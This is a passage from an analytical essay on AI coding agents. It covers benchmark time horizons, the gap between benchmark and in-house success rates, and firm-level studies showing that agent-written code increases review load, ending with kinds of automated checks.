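The experiments used two small open models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current coding agents. But they show that the same first steps can be harder in a long task than in a short one. Zhao's estimates from METR's data could therefore reflect harder beginnings rather than a rising risk of failure during the task. Zhao suggests that benchmarks include tasks with shared beginnings and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

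Sinha and colleagues provide further evidence that length itself matters. Every step in their running-total task is the same kind of lookup and addition, so longer versions don't require new skills. The larger models were almost perfect on the first step, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested this way, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, partly because models made more errors when their earlier errors were in the context.

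Making the models larger didn't fix this problem. Telling them to check their answers helped partly, and deleting the earlier turns helped more. Having them reason before each answer fixed it. But both models in Zhao's experiments reasoned before answering and still did worse on the longer tasks, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length.

Fresh starts helped in Zhao's experiments too. When Qwen3-8B was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value after step 24, its error rate fell to about that of an ordinary 24-step task. If agents became less likely to fail as they worked, a fresh start should have raised the error rate. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to stop at a sensible point, confirm that the work so far is right, and hand the rest to a new session with only the files it needs. The benefit depends on that confirmation. Zhao's program already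 had the correct value after step 24, but a developer halfway through a feature has to check that the work is correct.

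## Do benchmark results carry over to real work?

A program could check every value in Zhao's experiments, and programs score the tasks behind METR's time horizons. Much of a developer's work has no such check, and the person who asked for it may not know exactly what they want until they see it. An agent with a long time horizon on benchmarks could therefore have a much shorter one on real work. The evidence so far suggests that it does, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the method of measurement.

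### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can complete them from the instructions alone, but real work often depends on things nobody wrote down. A developer asked to fix a fault in the billing system may remember that a colleague tried the obvious fix and had to undo it. An agent has only the information it can find in the files and instructions.

On METR's tasks, both the agent and the person start with little or no background knowledge. On a real project that the person already knows and the agent doesn't, the agent is more likely to fail, and the task counts as shorter because the person finishes it sooner.

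Benchmarks also define success precisely enough for a program to score the results. A request at work might be to make search faster, with no mention of how much faster or how much memory the new version may use. An agent that guesses these requirements wrong can do competent work that doesn't meet them. Even when the goal is clear, tests only show whether code does the right thing for particular inputs. They don't usually show whether the code duplicates something elsewhere in the project or whether the next developer will be able to understand it.

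Some results also take a long time to judge, which affects training as well as use. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. A company can run thousands of attempts at a bug fix in a day, but some decisions take six months to prove right or wrong.

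Real work isn't always harder for agents, though. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September post about how its researchers use coding agents, staff reported that agents excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This work depends on many local details, but an agent can read the logs, and a failed job often produces an error message. This quick feedback may make up for much of the context the agent lacks.

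It is hard to say in general which features of a task matter most. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses about where agents do unusually well and found little or no support for any of them, though its author mostly blames the limits of the data and method. So there is no standard way to convert a benchmark time horizon into one for a particular job.

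### Messier tasks and stricter judges

METR noticed the problem early. In the 2025 data of Kwa and colleagues, models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. On a 16-point messiness scale, the average was about 3 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The best models in that study are now long out of date, so the result is mainly useful as history.

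In a 2025 follow-up, METR also found that agents did substantially worse on the same tasks when people assessed the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' tests about 38% of the time, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. They had problems such as missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

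*AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that, in a later comparison, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed the SWE-bench tests, because of code quality and broken conventions. If reviewers rejected half regardless of task length, an agent that passed the tests on 90% of short tasks would produce acceptable work on 45% of them, so it would have no 50% horizon. Reviewers probably reject small changes less often than large ones, but the example shows why halving the success rate isn't the same as halving the horizon.

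A rejection in such a study may also exaggerate the problem, because SWE-bench gives the agent no chance to respond to review comments. A human author who has given a function a confusing name would rename it and resubmit the change, and an agent can do that too. Some rejected changes might need five minutes' work and others a complete rewrite. However, each further round takes a reviewer's time, which automated scores don't count.

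### Tasks that call for judgment

In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks relevant to automating AI research for which a program can't determine the right answer. In one of these, the test-design task from the first section, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, so a design must be able to clear the bar without being useful to them.

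In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This was one of five tasks that METR (2026) used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments. The task tests how well models assess work rather than how well they produce it. An agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one may also fail to notice when its own plan rests on a bad one.

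METR's conclusions are much more favourable when a program can score the result. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. But it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

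The two judgment tasks suggest that agents' success on tasks with automatic scores is a poor guide to their success on tasks without them. But neither task is much like ordinary programming, so they aren't enough to show that an agent can't choose a sensible database design.

### What OpenAI found in its own use

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on agents doing real work. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

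Over the previous six months, a person had corrected or redirected the agent at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

A count of interventions doesn't show how much help the agents needed. One intervention might be a sentence about which dataset to use, and another might be half an hour of debugging. Researchers may also have intervened because they had changed their minds, not because the agent had failed.

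A follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), included estimates of how often agents succeeded without any intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) report these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
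|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The description of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) presents the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate, which is an overstatement because agents may have completed some of the remaining tasks with help.

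OpenAI measures success rates with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines the tasks researchers delegated and determines whether they succeeded. OpenAI groups tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR mostly times people doing its tasks. OpenAI's September analysis left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Vague requests are presumably more likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the remaining tasks may resemble benchmark tasks more than researchers' work as a whole does.

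The classifier may also make mistakes, for example by counting broken work as functional because the agent's summary was confident. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It also changed its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

The rise from 23% to 46% doesn't necessarily mean that agents became twice as good, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the success rates above would produce an overall rate of 52%. If monitoring later made up 80% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68% even though the agents hadn't improved.

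Between January and August, the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably at OpenAI. Monitoring has a high success rate, so this growth may have raised the overall success rate without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also have become better at writing instructions. But changes in what they delegate could also hide progress. As people come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate. Delegation of longer and higher-level tasks did become more common during the year, though high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents produced.

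### How much shorter are horizons at work?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the OpenAI data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He also used internal figures from Google, which it published in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document describing the model. Naam compared the 80% horizons inside the two companies with three figures from benchmarks and forecasts:

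| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark estimate for the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 12-minute figure is compatible with agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. If the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands are typically near the geometric middle, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, then METR's curve through the October success rates has a steepness of 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

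That 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the results because it lies far below the range of the data. It would be 10 minutes if agents had succeeded on 37% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, and 24 minutes if they had succeeded on 33%. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes, so it is a better basis for comparison. It is still only about an eighteenth of the roughly 40 hours that METR's November results suggest for GPT-6 Astra.

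Naam's benchmark estimates are METR-style horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, rather than METR measurements. One objection Naam addresses is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, and this is a serious problem for the 26.7-hour figure. If 80% horizons are between a sixth and a tenth of 50% horizons, as METR found for the latest models in the earlier table, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 160 to 270 hours, several times METR's own November result.

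The same-model comparison gives multiples of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are much better estimates of the gap than 133 and 177. If Naam used the same internal horizons for this comparison, these multiples correspond to benchmark horizons of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Both are within the four to seven hours that a 50% horizon of 40 hours would suggest.

A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the gap between those two companies' results and those of the leading models, but not the gap between a model's benchmark results and its results at work. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures, and he calls its secrecy irresponsible.

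According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The measure doesn't show how often Claude fails when it works alone, so it can't be converted into a horizon. METR has seen more evidence, but it says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

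The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to find a bug in code that has none. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its set, but nobody does this for a day's work at OpenAI. Even a small share of impossible tasks matters a great deal at 80% success. Take the agent from the first section, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 0.6, and suppose that it always fails a certain share of tasks at every length:

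| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 10% | 8 hours 16 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 15% | 6 hours 37 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 5 hours 7 minutes | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by nine tenths, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap at 80% success, but not an 18-fold gap at 50%. Someone who delegates an impossible task still loses time when the agent fails, but the failure isn't evidence that a person would have done better. A fair comparison would need to include how often OpenAI's researchers finish the same kinds of tasks themselves.

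The 18-fold gap may arise partly because METR bases task length on the time people new to the project need, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time a researcher who knows the system would need. In METR's small comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same work. If that difference applied at OpenAI, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would equal 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, and the gap could nearly disappear.

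The shorter horizon would still be valid. When developers ask whether an agent can take over an afternoon's work, they mean an afternoon of their own time, not that of someone unfamiliar with the work, so OpenAI's internal figures are the better guide to that question.

### The level and the rate

These comparisons mostly concern the level of performance. They show that the tasks agents can complete alone are much shorter, measured by the time an insider would need, than benchmark horizons suggest. They don't show that agents are of little use, because an agent that needs help on half its tasks can still save a great deal of time if the help is brief. In a survey of 101 people reported in OpenAI's November post, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research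 judgment and complained about "AI slop".

How quickly performance at work is improving is a separate matter. Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly than the forecasts predict and that the gap is growing. He bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures for March as well as October gives a mixed answer:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
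|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved, which fits Naam's claim, but it is also more affected by small errors and impossible tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, agents must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so large improvements on hard tasks may barely change the 80% horizon. Changes in what researchers delegate could also have distorted both trends.

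If horizons doubled every 3.6 months both at work and on benchmarks, an 18-fold gap would mean that agents reached any given task length at work about 15 months after they reached it on benchmarks. If horizons at work instead doubled every five months, the gap would nearly double each year.

Nobody has a comparable rate of progress for tasks that depend on judgment. METR's ratings of models' evaluation designs rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in about a year, but these ratings have no natural unit, so they can't show whether progress is keeping pace with the time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

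## Does more code become more finished software?

An agent that succeeds at real tasks helps a firm only if its work reaches users. If human review limits how much software firms can finish, as Osmani and Ronacher argue, firms that adopt agents would write much more code, wait longer for reviews and finish little more than before. Data from firms broadly fits this. But the studies' findings differ on what reviewers did with the extra code, and some of the gain seems to be lost before any reviewer sees the code.

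### How Chen and Stratton compared firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the most thorough test. The two Harvard economists used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The data combine code from sites such as GitHub, tasks from the project tracker Jira, calendars and records of AI use at hundreds of firms. This let Chen and Stratton follow work from the first line of code to a resolved issue, meaning a finished task whose code is in use. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but didn't review its science.

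A firm's output might have grown without agents, so estimating their effect requires a comparison with firms that haven't adopted them yet. Suppose a firm adopts agents in May and goes from 100 to 150 pull requests a month, while a similar firm that doesn't adopt them until November goes from 100 to 115 over the same period. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 35 pull requests a month. Chen and Stratton used the firms' different adoption dates to make this kind of comparison across all of them.

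The method works only if adopters, without agents, would have followed the same trend as firms that adopted later or never. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents around the time they hired a new head of engineering who also changed how teams recorded their tasks. It also gets harder to check as adoption spreads, because fewer firms without agents remain for comparison.

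### What the November revision changed

Most reports of the study describe its 4 August 2026 version. Chen and Stratton revised it on 14 November with five more months of data, and some results changed. The August review figures below come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, and the November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

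| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data runs to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No clear change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The estimate for finished work changed the most. In August, Chen and Stratton found a small rise that could have been due to chance, and they ruled out a rise above 12%. The new estimate is above 12%. Headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) are therefore out of date, although the gap between code and finished work remains. The higher estimate may reflect better agents, more practice with them, or the different set of firms.

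In the new figures, each resolved issue takes about 19% more pull requests and 27% more lines of code than it did before agents. Chen and Stratton predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no sign in the August data that issues had grown, which could have explained the increase. Counting resolved issues may still miss some useful work. If a developer asks an agent for a small fix that nobody has entered in Jira, the fix adds to the code but not to the count.

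The coding assistants that came before agents had almost no effect on resolved issues in either version. Agents are the first tools in this data to show even a borderline gain in finished work.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341.4%, to nearly three times the level in the slower case. The model assumes that review can hold back production, so these figures estimate the effect of faster review if the model is right, but they are not additional evidence for the model.

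### More code, weaker drafts or stricter rules

Longer reviews don't necessarily mean that firms have too few reviewers. Agents may submit weaker drafts that need more correction, or firms may have tightened their rules for approving AI-generated code. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Wait for a reviewer | Comments on each change | Share of changes sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
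| More code, of the same quality | Longer | Same or fewer | Same |
| Weaker drafts | Longer, since changes come back | More | Larger |
| Stricter approval rules | Longer, mainly for senior engineers | More | Larger |

More code can't be the whole explanation. According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found that reviewers requested changes on 13% of pull requests before agents and about 25% afterwards, although pull requests hadn't grown significantly in size. Woodruff gives no newer figures for either result, but in the November version, code rose only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, which suggests that the average pull request is still only about 6% larger.

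The jump in change requests could by itself account for much of the missing output. For every 100 pull requests developers submitted before agents, 87 went through without a request for changes. Afterwards, the same developers submitted 123, and about 92 went through without one. They submitted 23% more pull requests, but only 6% more passed at the first attempt.

Weak drafts may not have caused most of the extra reviewing. If every rejected change comes back for review once, reviewers had 113 reviews to do before and 154 afterwards. The larger number of pull requests alone would have raised the total to 139, and the larger share sent back alone would have raised it to 125. By this count, volume added about twice as much work as rejections did. Counting comments gives a different answer, because comments per pull request rose by 35% while the number of pull requests rose by 23%.

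The November figures for staff time also point to the volume of pull requests. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, with coding labour down 22.7% and review labour up 43.4%. Review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. If the estimate covers all the time people spend on review, most of the 56% increase in review time is waiting. Woodruff reports that the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9% and the review itself by 58.5%, but the second figure may include hours when nobody was working on the change.

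This shift also means that firms can add reviewers to some extent, though in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code.

It is much harder to tell whether reviews take longer because drafts are weaker or because rules are stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated code caused outages, the firm required a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one person on that engineer's project could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. If firms introduce such rules when they adopt agents, the study counts the resulting delays as an effect of the agents. That is reasonable for a firm deciding whether to adopt agents, but it doesn't explain why reviews take longer.

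Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly in the November version, even though developers submitted many more pull requests. If drafts had been as good as before and reviewers had caught the same share of faults, bug reports should have risen by about a third. Either drafts had fewer serious faults, which is hard to reconcile with the extra change requests, or reviewers and tests caught more of them. Woodruff had written that overloaded teams approve code without really reading it, but he took this result as evidence that he had been wrong about most firms.

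The data therefore suggests a mix of more code and closer scrutiny. The scrutiny may be a response to weaker drafts, as Chen and Stratton's model allows, but they didn't measure draft quality directly. A reviewer might also leave more comments on a good change because nobody can explain why the agent wrote it that way.

### A firm that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper describes its results as closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and many of its projects were new.

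The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at about the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the data how much of it came from AI. The gain from starting to use AI was 44% in projects created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance.

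Developers could have met the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company's reviewers therefore had more changes to check and more to read in each:

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
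| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase, and the number of unreviewed lines of code grew even more.

The number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose from 39 to about 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Three changes a month can't be the most a person can read, even though the steady median looks like a fixed capacity for careful review, because a small number of reviewers did far more. The others may have lacked time, knowledge of the code or inclination.

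The company limited delays by letting more code bypass careful review. For pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 hours at the peak, and 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell because a growing share skipped this slower review.

He and colleagues also found fewer signs of weak drafts than Chen and Stratton did. Pull requests labelled as AI-generated took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and drew 9% more comments, than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. But they went through no more rounds of revision and were just as likely to be merged. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewing time. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the company decided which changes to label,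 and developers may have given agents the safer ones.

The contrast with the Jellyfish firms may come from the target, which rewarded merging. It may also be smaller than it seems, because He and colleagues had no records of resolved issues or releases and couldn't tell whether twice as many pull requests meant twice as many finished features. Chen and Stratton also found many more pull requests, but most of the gain disappeared when they looked at resolved issues.

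Public projects show a similar drop in human review, mainly among a few prolific contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-generated pull requests was lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, though weighting by contributor eliminated the gap. But among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

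### What reverts can and cannot reveal

Developers can undo a change that causes trouble with another pull request, called a revert. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even as human review declined. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if many of the unread changes had broken the product within days, developers would have had to revert them.

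Even if the share of pull requests that are reverted stays constant, users can face more problems as the total grows. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests a month and reverts 20. If it later merges 3,100 and reverts 62, the share is still 2%, but about three times as many changes have gone wrong. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold as AI use grew, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

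Developers often leave a faulty change in place and repair it with another. Agents make this easier, so reverts may become rarer even if faults don't. Pull requests for bug fixes grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than any other kind. Some of these fixes may have dealt with old bugs that developers finally had time for. He and colleagues found that developers were more likely to submit a fix in the week after an AI-generated change, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about as much. This suggests that they were busier in general rather than cleaning up after agents. The test was rough because it couldn't show whether a fix touched the same code as the earlier change.

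Reverts also depend on someone noticing the fault. A missing permission check can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Developers may never revert code that works but is hard to maintain, because other code depends on it by the time it becomes a problem.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people and found that agents introduced significantly more redundancy, often writing new code when the project already had something suitable. If an agent adds a second function for calculating sales tax, and both functions are correct, the tests pass and nobody has a reason to revert the change. But if the tax rate changes and a developer updates only the old function, the duplicate still uses the previous rate and some customers get the wrong price.

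Reviewers in that study expressed more neutral or positive emotions about agents' work than about people's. The paper suggests that reviewers check whether code works and don't notice repetition. That may be right, but tone is weak evidence of approval. Reviewers may be less inclined to get angry with a machine, and they can politely ask for a complete rewrite.

Drafts could be getting worse through hidden redundancy that leads to neither change requests nor reverts. If so, Chen and Stratton's review data and He and colleagues' revert data would both understate the problem. Hidden redundancy might also explain part of the 27% increase in code per resolved issue, as might harmless causes such as more thorough tests.

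### Losses before and after review

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found large losses of extra code at stages other than review, which suggests that a lack of reviewers is not the whole problem. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and records of their AI use, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

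Releases increased much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Pipeline Mag reports larger increases in commits (240%) and projects (80%) from a larger sample, but the same 30% increase in releases.

LeadDev also reports from the paper that developers using autonomous agents wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more pull requests and made 20% more releases. If these estimates are comparable, lines of code per pull request rose about fivefold, while pull requests per release rose less than 1.4-fold, so the biggest loss came before developers opened a pull request.

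A review queue can only delay code that developers have submitted. Some of the missing code was probably never meant for release, such as failed attempts, test data and personal experiments. Developers may also have spent time checking and discarding agents' work before showing it to anyone, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't speed up that human checking.

Release counts can miss extra output, since a team that releases an update every Friday will keep doing so even if each update contains twice as much. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Faster code review wouldn't help much if people don't want more apps.

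To explain these losses, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI can replace human effort in producing software. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that AI and people must work in fixed proportions and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. In the standard formula for this kind of production, with AI effort A, human effort H and a weight a for AI's importance, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

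output = (a × A^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI and human effort matter equally and human effort stays the same, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights, an elasticity this low means that increasing AI effort alone soon adds little. Human effort here includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting it to customers, as well as reviewing code.

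### Feeling faster and being faster

Developers' impressions are a poor guide to whether AI makes them faster. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes an early 2025 trial in which METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

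The slowdown appears to have ended. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools, in which developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. That reluctance also makes such trials harder to run as agents improve.

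Engineers have continued to overestimate how much coding agents speed up their work. In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026), the chief technology officer of Assembled, writes that engineers there kept saying they felt much faster after the company adopted agents. But the company was merging only slightly more pull requests, and the median wait for a first review had grown from 3.5 hours to more than 16. Each engineer noticed how quickly the agent produced code, but the review delay came later, often while the engineer was busy with something else.

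Vendors report such delays at many firms. Faros AI found 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer reviews among teams that used AI heavily. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that the median pull request had grown by 64%, according to Houck. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) found that the typical pull request in 261 projects grew from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026, and that 62% of approvals contained no words. These figures are weak evidence that reviewers can't keep up, because all three companies benefit if customers worry about review, and none ran a comparison as careful as Chen and Stratton's.

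However, they do cast doubt on the idea that weaker drafts explain the extra reviewing. The main evidence for that idea is that reviewers sent back more drafts even though the drafts were no larger. But DX, Reviewsaur and Faros AI all report larger pull requests, as do He and colleagues, who have no product to sell. If changes grew at many firms, some of the extra reviewing may be due to having more code to read. Firms that pay for Jellyfish may also be stricter than others about keeping changes small.

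### Too few reviewers or too few good drafts?

A blind comparison would show whether agents' drafts are weaker than people's. A firm could give people and agents tasks from the same list, remove anything that identifies the author, and have the same engineers review the results under the same rules. If reviewers still sent back agents' changes more often, the drafts themselves would be weaker. If the difference disappeared, reviewers had probably been holding AI-generated code to a higher standard. Experienced reviewers may recognise an agent's style, so the comparison might not be perfectly blind.

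Firms could also record separately how long a change waits for a reviewer, how long the reviewer works on it and how long it waits for the author to correct it. A shortage of reviewers should mainly lengthen the wait for a reviewer, while weak drafts should also lengthen the time spent reading and correcting, even when reviewers have little else to do. The 58.5% increase in Chen and Stratton's data is hard to interpret because it covers the whole time from first review to approval, which mixes these together.

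It would be better still for a large company to run an experiment. It could give randomly chosen teams more reviewing time from engineers who already know their code. Other teams would keep the same reviewers, but their developers would have to read and test every change before submitting it. If finished work rose mainly in the first group, reviewers were scarce, and if it rose mainly in the second, better drafts were the more urgent need. The company would have to count resolved issues rather than merged pull requests, because either group could merge more pull requests without finishing more work.

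Many of the remedies developers propose would address only one of these problems. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of AI-generated pull requests. They suggested limiting the review queue, sending changes to the people who own the code, and requiring evidence suited to the risk of each change. Limits reduce the volume, and sending changes to owners makes better use of a firm's reviewers. Only requiring evidence improves the changes themselves, and it takes up time that the agent was supposed to save the author.

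The two shortages also make each other worse. In the example based on the August figures, reviewers would regain about a tenth of their time if the share of changes sent back fell to its old level. Adding reviewers would shorten the wait but leave authors with as many corrections to make.

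## Can automated checks take over from human reviewers?

Automated checks could help with both unreliable agents and limited human review. They can find faults before an agent submits a change, so that reviewers get better drafts, and they can take over some of the reviewing. They are also easy to expand. If a firm's pull requests triple, it can rent three times as many computers the same day, but it can't quickly find more engineers who know its payment system.

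Many developers already rely on automated checks. Osmani, who uses agents to sort incoming pull requests for his open-source projects, cites GitHub's figure of over 60 million reviews by its Copilot reviewer, a tenfold increase in under a year. More than one in five reviews on GitHub now involve an agent.

### Four kinds of check

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis checks code, without running it, for known kinds of mistakes, such as using a value that might be missing. An AI reviewer reads a change, often with access to the rest of the project, and comments on it or approves it. A formal proof shows, in a language a computer can check, that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do.

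| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected results for the tested inputs | Whether those results are the right ones, and what happens with other inputs |
| Static analysis | The tool found none of the mistakes it looks for | Whether the program does what anyone wanted |
| AI review | A model found nothing it rated as serious | Whether the model missed a fault or misunderstood the purpose |
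| Formal proof | The program meets the statement for every input the statement covers | Whether the statement describes what people want |

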